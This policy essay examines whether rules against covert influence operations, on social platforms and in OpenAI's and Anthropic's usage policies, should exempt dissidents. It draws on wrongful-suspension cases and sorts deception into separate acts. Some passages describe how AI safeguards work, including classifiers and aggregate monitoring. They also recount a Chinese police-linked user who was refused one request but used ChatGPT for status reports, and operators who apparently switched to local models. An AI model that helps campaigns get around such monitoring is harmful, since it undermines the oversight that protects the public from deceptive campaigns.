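# Should AI safeguards treat dissidents' covert influence operations like state propaganda?

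## What counts as a covert influence operation

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion that deceives people about who is behind it or what it is for. AI developers forbid customers to use their models for such operations, and the bans cover fake personas, which are online characters with invented names, faces and histories. The bans apply both to a government propaganda office that wants imaginary citizens to praise the president and to an opposition group whose members use invented identities because writing under their own names would put them in prison. The two groups hide for opposite reasons, but their requests to the model may be almost identical.

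The members of the opposition group are dissidents, people who oppose a government that punishes peaceful opposition. The office makes state propaganda, political messaging that a government produces or pays for. Most people probably picture the covert form of state propaganda when they hear of influence operations, but companies define the term more broadly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) applies it to "deceptive attempts" to sway the public or a political result while hiding the actors' true identity or aims. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), also from OpenAI, uses much the same definition. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) defines influence operations as coordinated efforts to "manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". Neither company's definition mentions governments. Read literally, OpenAI's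 could cover a lone pamphleteer with a pen name, if the effort counted as "deceptive". Facebook's requires several people or accounts to act together.

Twitter's 2018 definition of an "information operation", quoted in the research survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), covered only manipulation that the company could reliably trace to a government or a state-linked actor. It would have excluded a dissident network, though Twitter's other rules might still have applied.

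### Facebook's rule and its two tiers

Much of the vocabulary for covert influence operations comes from Facebook, now owned by Meta. After it emerged that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, had exploited the platform to influence the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began publishing reports on such abuse. On 31 July 2018 Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, announced in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* that the company had removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for violating its "ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior" (Gleicher, 2018). Some months later the company defined this as several Pages or people acting in concert to deceive others about their identity or their activities. In October 2019 it added the requirement that fake accounts be central to the operation, which has shaped the field since.

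That condition excludes a lot. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats they did not intend to use at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, which inflated the expected attendance and embarrassed the campaign. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since the teenagers did not use fake accounts or try to mislead Facebook's users.

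Facebook insisted from early on that it judged conduct, not speech. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* (Gleicher, 2019) says the company removed two Russian operations that January because of the accounts' "behavior, not the content they post". Gleicher's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, published that October, explains that most of what such campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political discourse if real supporters shared it. In June 2026 OpenAI described a more recent case, in which a cluster of accounts, likely from China, generated comments blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI called the wider argument over American AI policy a legitimate debate, but it objected to the accounts hiding who was behind them.

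Judging behaviour also means a company does not have to decide whose cause is just, which is an advantage for a business that operates in nearly every country. The drawback is that neither true content nor a good cause counts in a network's favour.

Gleicher's October 2019 post contains an apparent contradiction. He wrote that Facebook acts neither on what a network says nor on who is behind it, and then announced different treatment according to who is behind it:

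| Who runs the campaign | What Facebook removes | When it tells the public |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, non-government | All accounts, Pages and groups directly involved, genuine ones included | In a regular report; at once if the case bears on a civic event, poses imminent harm or involves a new technique or a significant new actor |
| A foreign actor, or anyone acting for a government | Everything on the platform connected with the operation and with the people and organisations behind it | At the time of removal |

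The contradiction disappears if the actor's identity affects only the penalty, not whether a network has broken the rule. Facebook's rule was actor-neutral, meaning that it judged conduct regardless of who was responsible or what cause they served. Its penalties were context-sensitive and could depend on who was acting and against whom. Gleicher called operations that a government runs against its own citizens particularly concerning, because they can combine deception with the real-world power of a state. He offered no corresponding leniency to the citizens. A domestic group that existed mainly to run manipulation campaigns faced permanent removal even in the milder of the two tiers. Below both tiers was ordinary "inauthentic behaviour", which *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) described as often financially motivated and aimed at spreading content more widely. Facebook's responses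 to this behaviour started at warnings and reduced distribution.

Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) still set out two tiers, but the company has since changed them. Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol (2024), in *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media*, found that its foreign-or-government label did not cover all the years from 2018 to 2022. Meta's current standard, *Inauthentic Behavior*, is "agnostic of content or ideology". It still has a separate entry for foreign interference but no longer has one for government interference. Foreign interference now means coordinated inauthentic behaviour whose operators are in a different country from their target audience.

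This test is awkward for dissidents, many of whom live abroad because they are dissidents. Under a literal reading, an exile who uses fake accounts to reach compatriots at home commits foreign interference, while an army that does the same to its own population commits only the general offence. The published text attaches no separate penalty to the foreign kind, so the difference may be only in the label. Meta does act against armies. Its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers the removal of a network that the company attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. The network's operators had posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province of Pakistan, to spread nationalist messages there. Meta has also closed accounts belonging to Iranian exiles in Albania under the same ban, as Mugurtay and colleagues note.

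### Five acts under one label

The term "covert influence operation" covers several practices that can occur separately. The mildest is hiding who is speaking. A woman who publishes one accurate article about prison conditions under a pen name has hidden her identity, but she hasn't invented other speakers.

People can hide that they are coordinating without using false names. Suppose a dozen people agree on an argument and each sends it to a newspaper in the same week, signed with a real name and expressing an honest opinion. The editor will think they arrived at the view independently. Everything in the letters is true, but they mislead by leaving out the coordination. A hidden sponsor can also work through people who do not know they have one. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) includes cases of seemingly unwitting freelancers in Africa who ran Pages for Russia-based actors, although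 those Pages also posed as local media.

Inventing speakers is a separate tactic. The usual tool is the sockpuppet, a false online persona whose controller pretends to be a separate person. A large enough set of sockpuppets produces astroturfing, the presentation of an organised campaign as a spontaneous popular one. The purpose is usually to make a view seem more widely or more independently held than it is. An organiser can invent speakers without hiding its own identity or misstating facts about the subject. For example, a charity could publish, under its own name and logo, a brochure of testimonies from villagers who do not exist, and every statement in it about the local water supply could be correct.

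Impersonation uses the authority of a real person or organization. Someone who sends out a ministry's actual filing deadline on a copy of its letterhead has impersonated the ministry, even though they invented no persona, coordinated with no one and stated the deadline correctly. Impersonation overlaps with concealment, since any false signature also hides the true author, but a pen name hides the author without using anyone else's authority.

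Stating falsehoods, finally, needs no disguise. A minister can lie on television, alone and under a real name.

Actual operations tend to mix these acts, which is one reason people conflate them. The International Burke Institute, the supposed expert community at the centre of the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One was a genuine piece on migration policy, republished under the name of a professor of food science. The scholarship was real, but its attribution and the institution presenting it were deceptive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cruder and far larger Chinese operation. By its operator's account, it combined thousands of fake accounts with forged documents and the impersonation of US officials to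 intimidate critics of the Chinese government.

Written rules also divide the acts differently. Meta's general standard used to forbid deceiving people about the popularity of content as well as about identity. The current version lists identity and origin but no longer includes popularity. The popularity clause remains in the advertising version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* rule.

Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harm as independent dimensions. A hate group whose members use their own names is authentic and harmful, while dissidents and other anonymous protesters are inauthentic but harmless. This distinction is useful, but they concede that harm depends partly on the observer, and a government will always find its opponents harmful. Their example of harmless inauthenticity is also narrow. It covers participants in the Arab Spring, the uprisings of 2011, who concealed their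 identities to escape surveillance and reprisal. That is comparable to using a pen name, so the example doesn't show how to classify a dissident who invents supporters.

### Twelve activists and five requests

An invented case helps to keep the acts apart. Twelve activists, some of them inside a repressive country and the rest abroad, ask an AI model for help with five things:

1. a true article, to appear under a pen name;
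2. an artificial presenter to read true news on video, so that nobody can identify a reporter;
3. a spokesperson persona, with one name and one biography, that several members will share;
4. two hundred invented citizens who call for a strike;
5. a forged ministry memo.

The article only hides who is speaking. The presenter hides who the reporters are, and it also invents a speaker if viewers don't know that the face is artificial. The shared spokesperson is certainly an invented speaker, and it makes the audience underestimate how many people are speaking. The two hundred citizens make the audience overestimate that number, since only twelve people are behind them, and their agreement looks spontaneous although a single group scripted it. The memo impersonates a real body. It would probably state falsehoods too, although a forger can also reproduce an order that a ministry really gave.

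All five requests come from the same people, who face the same danger, so a rule based only on who is asking would require the same answer to all of them. A rule against "fake personas" would cover at least the third and fourth without distinguishing between them.

### Three layers of safeguards

AI companies enforce their limits in three layers. The first is the usage policy, a published list of what customers may not do with the service. A policy alone stops nobody, and OpenAI describes its *Usage policies* (2026) as only one part of a broader set of protections. The second layer is the model, which the company trains to refuse some requests. The third is monitoring, backed by the power to suspend or ban accounts.

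Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains how the last of these works for the company's Claude models. Classifiers, which are also versions of Claude, monitor live conversations for particular kinds of violation. When one detects a likely problem, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Staff also look for patterns across an account and may warn its owner or close it. For some misuse, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries together, because certain activities look like violations only in aggregate. It gives automated influence operations as an example. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules.

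In the Chinese case, more than one layer of safeguards applied to the same user. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert operation against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same person used it to edit status reports on such operations, a task that looks like office work. OpenAI later banned the account. It learned from the reports that the operation had apparently gone ahead without its model.

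Social platforms and AI companies see different evidence. Meta can see accounts, the connections among them, what they post and often roughly where the operators are. It cannot see who drafted the text, and it acknowledges in its 2026 threat report that it cannot see activity outside its own services. An AI company sees the request before anything has appeared in public, sometimes with the user's explanation and several rounds of correction, but it generally cannot see where the text goes next. A few angry lines in the voice of a bus driver might be for a novel, a class on rhetoric or a sockpuppet account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore emphasises patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges with the model.

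Companies partly close the gap by sharing leads. Meta passed its findings on one Russian network to OpenAI, which investigated and removed activity from the same network. Meta's inquiry into the Pakistani network began with information from another company. Such exchanges help most with large operations that leave traces in several places. Two hundred invented citizens would need accounts somewhere, and a platform might notice that the accounts behave alike. With the pen-name article, an AI company would have much less evidence, only one request and whatever the activists felt safe explaining about themselves.

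## How rules against fake accounts have silenced dissidents

Social media companies were removing fake accounts for years before AI companies banned covert influence operations, and they have sometimes removed legitimate users by mistake, an error known as a false positive. Many of the best-known cases involve critics of authoritarian governments, who lost their accounts for different reasons. In some cases an automated filter made an error, or investigators may have included too many accounts in a suspected network. In others, the platform required legal names, or a government's supporters filed false complaints. The differences matter because permission to deceive would not help a dissident whom a spam filter suspended by accident.

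### Twitter's filters and the Tiananmen anniversary

On the night of 31 May 2019, accounts began to disappear from Chinese-language Twitter, four days before the thirtieth anniversary of the army's killing of pro-democracy demonstrators in Beijing. Many users assumed the Chinese government was responsible, and US senator Marco Rubio wrote that Twitter had become a Chinese government censor.

Twitter blamed its own routine enforcement and denied that the Chinese authorities had mass-reported the suspended accounts. In the statement, quoted in B&T's *Twitter Slammed For Removing Anti-China Accounts On Eve Of Tiananmen Square Anniversary*, the company said that it challenged 8–10 million accounts a week over spam and other manipulation, and that it had suspended a number of accounts that week as part of this work. It said a "significant proportion" of them had broken its rules by spamming, behaving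 inauthentically or evading earlier bans. But some had been commenting on China, and Twitter apologised for its errors.

The number of people who lost their accounts is uncertain. The New York Times' *Twitter Takes Down Accounts of China Dissidents Ahead of Tiananmen Anniversary* (2019) cites one human rights worker's figure of more than 100 users. Activists spoke of hundreds, inside and outside China, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019). NTD's *Twitter suspends accounts critical of Chinese regime days before Tiananmen anniversary* gives the highest figure, more than 1,000, but attributes it only to what "some say". Twitter's statement gave no total. The three figures could all be honest, since each person could count only the accounts they knew about.

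Some evidence supports Twitter's version. The suspensions hit human rights lawyers, activists and students, but The New York Times found that they also hit Chinese nationalists, whom Beijing would have had little reason to silence. Sasha Gong, a former Voice of America journalist who lost her own account, told NTD that every suspended account she had located was critical of the government. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a critic who looks for missing accounts will mostly find those of other critics.

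Twitter's weekly figure also helps to explain how a fairly accurate system could make mistakes on this scale. Suppose that 0.01% of the accounts it challenged, one in ten thousand, were legitimate:

- 8,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800
- 10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000

Between 800 and 1,000 legitimate users would then face a wrongful challenge every week, or roughly 42,000 to 52,000 a year. The error rate is an assumption, chosen to be low. Fewer users would be wrongly suspended at this rate, because a challenged user can typically keep using the account after confirming a phone number or passing a test for bots.

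The result is close to the highest count from 2019, but the two aren't comparable, because random errors would have been scattered across the whole world. If Chinese-language critics made up one in a thousand of the accounts that Twitter challenged, an error rate of 0.01% would have hit about one of them a week. More than a hundred were hit in several hours, which means the errors were concentrated and the filter was reacting to something these accounts had in common.

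Twitter did not say what that was. James Griffiths, a CNN producer, wondered whether Chinese dissident accounts had unusually many bots among their followers. The users' own precautions may also have contributed. Twitter is blocked in China, so people there need special software to reach it. From late 2018, police across the country had been detaining Twitter users and forcing them to delete their posts and then their accounts. Someone who returned after that with a new account, no real name and a foreign connection might have looked a lot like a spammer. If this conjecture is right, a filter that ignored politics could still most affect the people with the most to fear from their government.

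Twitter said that all the affected users in China should be able to recover their accounts. On the anniversary, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found that some prominent accounts were back but many remained suspended, and it described "real fear and uncertainty" among Chinese-language activists. Yaxue Cao, who edits the human rights site China Change, told The New York Times that she believed Twitter was trying to do good. But she called its explanation "inadequate, if not feeble" in a tweet quoted in TNW's *Twitter accidentally blocked accounts of China dissidents ahead of Tiananmen anniversary* (2019). Even a successful appeal might have come too late, since an activist who regained an account on 5 June had missed the anniversary.

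Rights groups complained in CIHRS's *Open Letter to Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube* that Twitter had suspended Egyptian dissidents en masse in early October 2019, directly after protests broke out against President Sisi.

### The Tunisian accounts

Twitter's errors came from a process that ran every day. The people who lost their accounts in Tunisia the following year may instead have been caught up in one specific investigation.

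On 29 and 30 May 2020, Facebook disabled the accounts of about 60 people, most of them in Tunisia, and told them the decision was final. They included the radio host Haythem El Mekki and the blogger Sarah Ben Hamadi, as well as DJs, a street artist and a restaurant owner. Tunisia had an elected government by then, so few of them were dissidents in the strict sense, though several had been. One blogger still used the name Arabasta, which he had adopted to avoid repression under the dictator Zine el Abidine Ben Ali.

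On 4 June, Facebook told the Tunisian news site Meshkal that it had removed "a small number of profiles" because of a technical error and had restored them (Meshkal, *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists*, 2020). The next day it announced the deliberate removal of a much larger network of 182 user accounts, 446 Pages, 96 groups and 209 Instagram accounts, which it traced to UReputation, a Tunisian public relations firm (Facebook, *May 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report*, 2020). The network had used fake accounts to pose as locals in French-speaking African countries and had run Pages that posed as independent news outlets. An investigation published the same day by DFRLab (2020), a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found that the operation had tried to influence several presidential elections, including Tunisia's. About 3.8 million accounts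 followed the network's Pages.

Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, told the NBC News reporter Olivia Solon that many of the 60 people had taken part in UReputation's operation but about 20 had not (Solon, 2020). He said that a technical error had swept in those 20, although Facebook had reviewed the network three times beforehand, and that the company had restored their accounts within hours. Three people whose accounts were still down, a DJ, an event promoter and an artist, told Solon that they did not understand how Facebook had linked them to the campaign, but Gleicher stood by the removals.

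His answer settles what Facebook believed, but outsiders could not check it. The best independent numbers come from IWatch, a Tunisian transparency group with a special channel for reporting problems to Facebook. Its president said in a televised debate on 8 June that IWatch had asked Facebook to restore 56 accounts and that Facebook had restored 22 of them, out of 28 it restored in Tunisia altogether. After reading the reports on UReputation, IWatch checked its list again and found 13 people who had worked for the firm, none of whom had regained their accounts. That leaves 21 people whose accounts Facebook had not restored and whom IWatch had not identified as employees. They might have been contractors or people who happened to know the firm's staff, but Facebook published nothing that showed which.

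The rule itself could have led Facebook to remove more accounts. A Facebook spokesperson told DFRLab that the company had treated UReputation's activity as foreign interference, which carries heavier penalties, so an employee could lose a genuine personal account as well as the fake ones. El Mekki believed that Facebook had gone further and treated anyone who was friends with an employee, or who had run a Page or shared a group with one, as part of UReputation. He told Meshkal that he had partly worked this out himself and partly heard it from a source he would not name. It would explain why all four administrators of a restaurant's Page lost their accounts at once, but other errors could also explain that.

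Andy Carvin, who led the DFRLab investigation, thought Facebook had removed the innocent accounts by accident. They disappeared at the same time as the UReputation accounts but were not in the data Facebook had shared with him. His judgement is informed, but it relies on that data, and Meshkal points out that Facebook was one of the Atlantic Council's largest donors in 2018.

Having the right contacts helped people recover their accounts. Benoit Delmas, a French journalist in Tunis, regained his five to seven minutes after he and his magazine contacted Facebook's directors in France. The restaurant owner recovered his half an hour after he spoke to IWatch. Some users without such contacts sent identity documents through the ordinary support page, but Facebook still rejected their appeals, according to Access Now's *Transparency required* (2020), written by two digital rights advocates. Facebook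 also closed replacement accounts. Emen Hattab, an artistic director, told the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 that a new Instagram account lasted three days before Facebook closed it (*Tunisia*, 2020). Facebook's policy was to keep removing accounts connected with networks it had already taken down. That is sensible against a firm like UReputation, but it also keeps shutting out people whom Facebook has wrongly placed in a network.

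There were similar complaints before the one from Tunisia. Access Now also names three Egyptians, including the activist Hend Nafea and the artist Ganzeer, whose accounts Facebook disabled during an operation against coordinated inauthentic behaviour in September 2019. Campaigners often mention these cases together with those of Syrian and Palestinian journalists who lost accounts in spring 2020. Those journalists mostly blamed Facebook's rules on terrorism, so their cases provide little evidence about the effects of rules on deception.

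### Real names

The organisers of "We Are All Khaled Said" really had broken the rule. Police in Alexandria beat Khaled Said, a 28-year-old Egyptian, to death in June 2010. Several activists, including the Google executive Wael Ghonim, set up a Facebook page in his memory and used it to organise silent protests against torture. They ran it under fake names so that the police would not do the same to them.

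Facebook disabled the page on 25 November 2010, the evening before a planned day of protest, when it had more than 300,000 followers, according to Global Voices' *Egypt* (2010). MacKinnon (2012) explains in *Facebookistan and Googledom* that Facebook notified the organisers that administrators had to use their real identities. The organisers happened to know people in Silicon Valley and at international human rights groups, who reached Facebook's executives. The page was back in less than 24 hours, after the organisers handed control to Nadine Wahab, an Egyptian living in Washington who was willing to prove her identity to Facebook's staff. She made her role public only after the revolution that removed President Hosni Mubarak in 2011.

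The organisers' fear was reasonable. A week after the shutdown, a military tribunal sentenced Ahmed Hassan Bassyouni to six months in prison for a Facebook page that advised people on applying to join the army. His lawyer said all the information was already public. Bassyouni had used his real name because he had not realised he was doing anything risky.

The Khaled Said page resembles one of the twelve activists' requests, the article under a pen name. Its organisers hid who they were, but nothing in MacKinnon's account suggests that they invented supporters. Under the compromise that saved the page, Facebook knew who ran it but the public still did not. This worked because Wahab lived abroad and was willing to take responsibility. A group with nobody outside the country would have had to trust Facebook with a name that the police wanted.

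Two months later Facebook closed the account of the Chinese journalist Michael Anti, whose legal name is Zhao Jing. *China blogger angered over losing Facebook account* (Tran, 2011), an Associated Press report, says staff told him by email that he had to use the name on his government ID. Anti was barely hiding his identity, since he had written under that name for about a decade, including for the New York Times, and it appeared on the documents for his Harvard fellowship. "Zhao Jing" would have misled his readers more. Anti was particularly annoyed that he had lost his account while Mark Zuckerberg's dog had a Facebook page. *Michael Anti's exile from Facebook over 'real-name policy'*, from the Committee to Protect Journalists, adds that he had used the account for three years before anyone objected and that he lost about a thousand contacts with it.

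Facebook had serious reasons for requiring real names. Tim Sparapani, its public policy director and a former lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told MacKinnon that authenticity let the company be more permissive about what people said. In his experience, the worst abuse came from people hiding behind fake identities. Dave Willner, who wrote the rules on hate and harassment, thought most people would behave better under their own names. Even if both men were right about most users, their reasons did not address the danger to Egyptians whose real names could lead the police to them. Senator Dick Durbin raised this objection in a February 2011 letter to Zuckerberg, quoted by RFE/RL, in which he wrote that the ban on pseudonyms surely helped the Egyptian and Tunisian governments to monitor activists.

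Facebook made matters worse by enforcing its rule unevenly. Many people used joke names for years without trouble because the company concentrated on accounts that behaved unusually or that other users reported. Activists were more exposed because they are conspicuous and have enemies. York, a writer on digital rights, pointed out that anyone who disliked an activist could report the account as fake or bully others into reporting it. One user, Najat Kessler, sent Facebook the identification it had requested but never got her account back.

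### When governments file the complaints

Complaints were a poor guide to misconduct even when nobody organised them. MacKinnon found that Facebook's hate and harassment team received two million reports a week around 2011, and that only about 20% concerned material that met the company's definition of abuse. The other 1.6 million must have included many honest disagreements, and their volume made deliberately false complaints harder to spot.

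The Intercept's *Facebook Lets Vietnam's Cyberarmy Target Dissidents, Rejecting a Celebrity's Plea* (2020) describes E47, a private Facebook group whose more than 3,400 members coordinated large numbers of false complaints against dissidents, exiled bloggers and independent news outlets. Reporters gained access to the group and found that soldiers and police officers appeared to be among its most active members. Its name resembled that of Force 47, a military unit of 10,000 people whose creation state media had announced in 2017, but The Intercept could not establish whether the unit ran the group. Some members used false names, but many posted as themselves, with photographs in uniform.

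E47's openness protected it from Facebook's rules. The singer and democracy activist Mai Khoi first warned the company about E47 in October 2018. In a call in December 2019, Alex Warofka, a product policy manager for human rights, told her that Facebook had investigated and found nothing that met its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which required inauthentic accounts as well as coordination. Mai Khoi asked why Facebook had no policy against coordinated authentic behaviour and, by her account, he had no answer. Warofka also said that Facebook did not consider the source of a complaint: "We don't care if it's a government reporting it."

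That rule is actor-neutral, with an unattractive result. Members of a state's security forces could coordinate openly to get its critics removed from Facebook, which would judge each complaint as though an ordinary user had sent it. E47 also passed names to the police. In June 2018 a member shared the profile of Nguyen Quoc Duc Vuong, who had joined a protest, and a man who identified himself as a police officer from Lam Dong province offered to help. Police arrested Vuong the following year, though the post may not have caused the arrest, and a court in the province sentenced him to eight years in prison in July 2020.

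Facebook eventually wrote a rule against mass reporting that treated governments no differently from anyone else. The rule forbade people to work together to get an account wrongly removed, whether or not they used real names. In July 2021 Facebook took down the group E47 after Reuters asked about it, according to a Reuters story printed as Cyprus Mail's *Influencer army wages information warfare on Facebook* (2021). Many Force 47 groups stayed up because their members used real names. That December the company removed another Vietnamese network, whose members had sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual targets. They had relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, according to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021). Many also turned the ban on fake accounts against genuine ones by posing as their targets on fake accounts and then reporting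 the real people as impostors, according to the fuller findings quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*.

One of the targets, Nguyen Van Dai, told Radio Free Asia that complaints had got his account suspended five times in 2021, for about a month each time. He was delighted by the takedown, but it did not end the practice. Global Voices' *How Vietnam's state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023) describes mass complaints that still led to frequent suspensions of the pro-democracy group Viet Tan's page.

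Chinese police appear to use false reporting as one part of a much larger system to silence critics. The evidence comes from the ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had the model edit status reports. The user called the work "cyber special operations" and mentioned more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics on over 300 foreign platforms. According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and other reports referred to equivalent teams elsewhere. Some of the work was offline. In one case, according to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

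Abusive complaints recur throughout these reports. The user described accusing dissidents of made-up violations, sometimes with AI-generated screenshots as evidence. Officials had also forged US county court documents to persuade a platform to remove content, though they apparently did not follow through. One target was Hui Bo, a critic of the government on X. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints against Hui's replies and created dozens of lookalike accounts. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but in late November 2025 it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that search results showed copies of it instead of the original.

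The propaganda seems to have been much less effective. By the user's own figures, one unit published more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments. If the claims about Hui are accurate, a unit whose posts drew little response still made a critic harder to find.

The plan ChatGPT refused to help with targeted Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. The user had asked for it in the middle of that month, after she criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia, and returned by the end of the month with a status report on the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on several platforms, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. The posts had almost no audience. The most-viewed meme the investigators recorded on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user complained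 that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, the operators probably used Chinese models on their own machines instead. That is plausible, since the user described the unit using such models in other work, but OpenAI's report does not identify the tool used for this campaign.

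### What an exemption would have changed

These cases seem to support exempting dissidents from the rules against covert influence operations. One way to test that argument is to imagine that the exemption had existed at the time.

An exemption allowing dissidents to use sockpuppets would have done little for the people in these cases. Twitter's filter suspended the Chinese users in 2019 without anyone deciding whether they were dissidents, so nobody would have applied the exemption until they appealed. By then they needed only to show that they were real people. The Tunisians who protested said they had not run fake accounts, and they did not ask for permission to. In Vietnam, Nguyen Van Dai needed Facebook to recognise that the complaints against him were false.

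Better enforcement would have helped. Twitter could have had a person check a sudden cluster of suspensions in one language before they took effect. Facebook could have told the Tunisians what connected them to UReputation so they could rebut it. Facebook had introduced an appeals process in mid-2011, after talks with activists and human rights groups, but the Tunisian experience suggests that in 2020 a contact inside the company was still more useful than an appeal. A company can also check more carefully when a user is in danger, without changing what it forbids. For instance, it could require a second review before it suspends a known human rights lawyer during a week of protests.

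The Khaled Said page is the clear exception. Even careful review would not have saved it, because its organisers had done exactly what the rule prohibited. They needed a different rule that let people hide their names, as did Anti to a lesser degree. But neither case involved invented citizens or false popularity, so neither supports an exemption for those tactics.

Publicised cases will include too many people who lost genuine accounts and too few dissidents who ran covert campaigns, as some exile groups have. People who lose genuine accounts have every reason to complain in public, but dissidents who lose a network of sockpuppets could not complain without admitting that they ran it. The cases can therefore show that platforms wrong legitimate users, but not how often the rules stop deception that someone might want to defend.

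All the victims here lost accounts on social platforms, and in the Chinese operation only the attackers used an AI service. AI companies could still repeat some of these failures. Their classifiers can misfire as Twitter's filters did, and a company that bans accounts in clusters can include accounts that don't belong. A hostile government should find it harder to get a dissident banned through false reports, since it normally can't see what the dissident asks a chatbot. But that privacy also makes wrongful bans harder for outsiders to notice. When Chinese lawyers and Tunisian radio hosts disappeared from social platforms, their followers noticed within hours. If an AI company wrongly banned one of the twelve activists, perhaps only the other eleven would know, and they might have good reason not to tell anyone.

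## What AI companies' rules say and whom they have banned

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts dissidents from its ban on deceptive campaigns. Both companies can make exceptions to their usage policies, but the only examples they give involve work for governments. An activist can still get a good deal of help from either company without breaking its rules. The amount of help depends on each policy's wording, which differs in ways that matter more under a dictatorship than in a democracy.

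### OpenAI's bans on deceit and campaigning

OpenAI's current policies took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services "to manipulate or deceive people", and gives impersonation and spam as examples. The same list bans political campaigning, lobbying, "foreign or domestic election interference" and "demobilization activities". These rules apply to all customers alike. OpenAI doesn't define deceit, so an activist can't tell from the policy whether using a pen name counts.

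OpenAI has restricted political and social media content for years. Its changelog for February 2021 records the "impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", a ban that applied regardless of the product's politics.

OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messaging at scale that argues, openly or by implication, for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure. The restriction applies to all users and to honest messages. A party may not use ChatGPT to write signed emails tailored to different groups of voters, even if a person reviews every email. It may use ChatGPT for research, internal memos and a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it restricts campaigning because the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

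This definition is based on competitive elections and fits other systems badly. An absolute monarch is not a candidate and leads no party, so ten thousand leaflets calling on him to abdicate would not be campaigning. Leaflets against a general who seized power would not count either, until he ran for president in a managed election. In a one-party state, OpenAI's definition covers bulk criticism of the ruling party because it is messaging against a political party. Taken literally, the definition gives critics of a king more freedom than critics of a communist party, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended.

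OpenAI's ban on "demobilization" raises a similar problem. The help page repeats the word without defining it, but it presumably means discouraging people from voting. Opposition groups often do that by calling for a boycott of an election they consider rigged. Anthropic forbids attempts to suppress turnout only when they work "through deception or intimidation", so its wording clearly allows an honest, signed call for a boycott. It is unclear whether OpenAI's wording does.

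The twelve activists want to call a strike, which involves no candidate, party or ballot measure, so they could probably ask ChatGPT to write an appeal for them to sign. Posing as two hundred invented citizens would still break the general ban on deceit.

### Anthropic's rule on fake personas

Anthropic's policy, in force since 12 November 2026, contains no general ban on political advocacy and goes into much more detail about deception. It forbids fake personas, accounts, media outlets and organisations that are meant to mislead people about where a message comes from, how widely a view is held, or whether they are dealing with a human. It gives sockpuppets and astroturfing as examples. It also forbids networks of seemingly independent websites that hide a common source, and building tools for other people's deceptive campaigns.

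A separate clause forbids customers to conceal who sponsors a message intended to influence public opinion or officials. This can apply even to people who use no fake personas. Suppose a foreign foundation pays for the activists' newsletter, in which every article is true and carries its author's real name. If the activists hide the grant because their government jails people who take foreign money, they are intentionally concealing a sponsor, and the clause makes no exception for that danger.

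Anthropic's earlier policies restricted political uses more than the current one does and described deception in less detail. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned "coordinated inauthentic behavior", Facebook's term, without explaining it, and barred businesses from political campaigning and lobbying. In June 2024 Anthropic forbade all users to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, that would have stopped a dissident from writing a signed essay against torture. The current policy has dropped the clause, which helps dissidents who are willing to speak openly. Neither earlier version limited its rules on deception to governments or treated deception by a government as a worse offence.

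The two companies therefore disagree most about honest campaigning. An opposition party that asked for fifty versions of a signed leaflet for fifty districts would break OpenAI's rule, but Anthropic has no rule against it. The policies lead to similar results on the activists' five requests, where the issue is deception. Entries marked "probably" in this table are interpretations, since neither policy discusses a case like the activists'.

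| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A true article under a pen name | Probably allowed, though "deceit" has no definition | Probably allowed if the pen name comes without an invented identity |
| An artificial presenter who reads true news | Probably allowed if viewers know the presenter is artificial | Probably allowed on the same condition |
| A spokesperson persona shared by several members | Probably forbidden as deceit | Forbidden if the audience is meant to believe in the person |
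| Two hundred invented citizens | Forbidden as deceit | Forbidden as astroturfing |
| A forged ministry memo | Forbidden as impersonation | Forbidden as impersonation and as a falsified government document |

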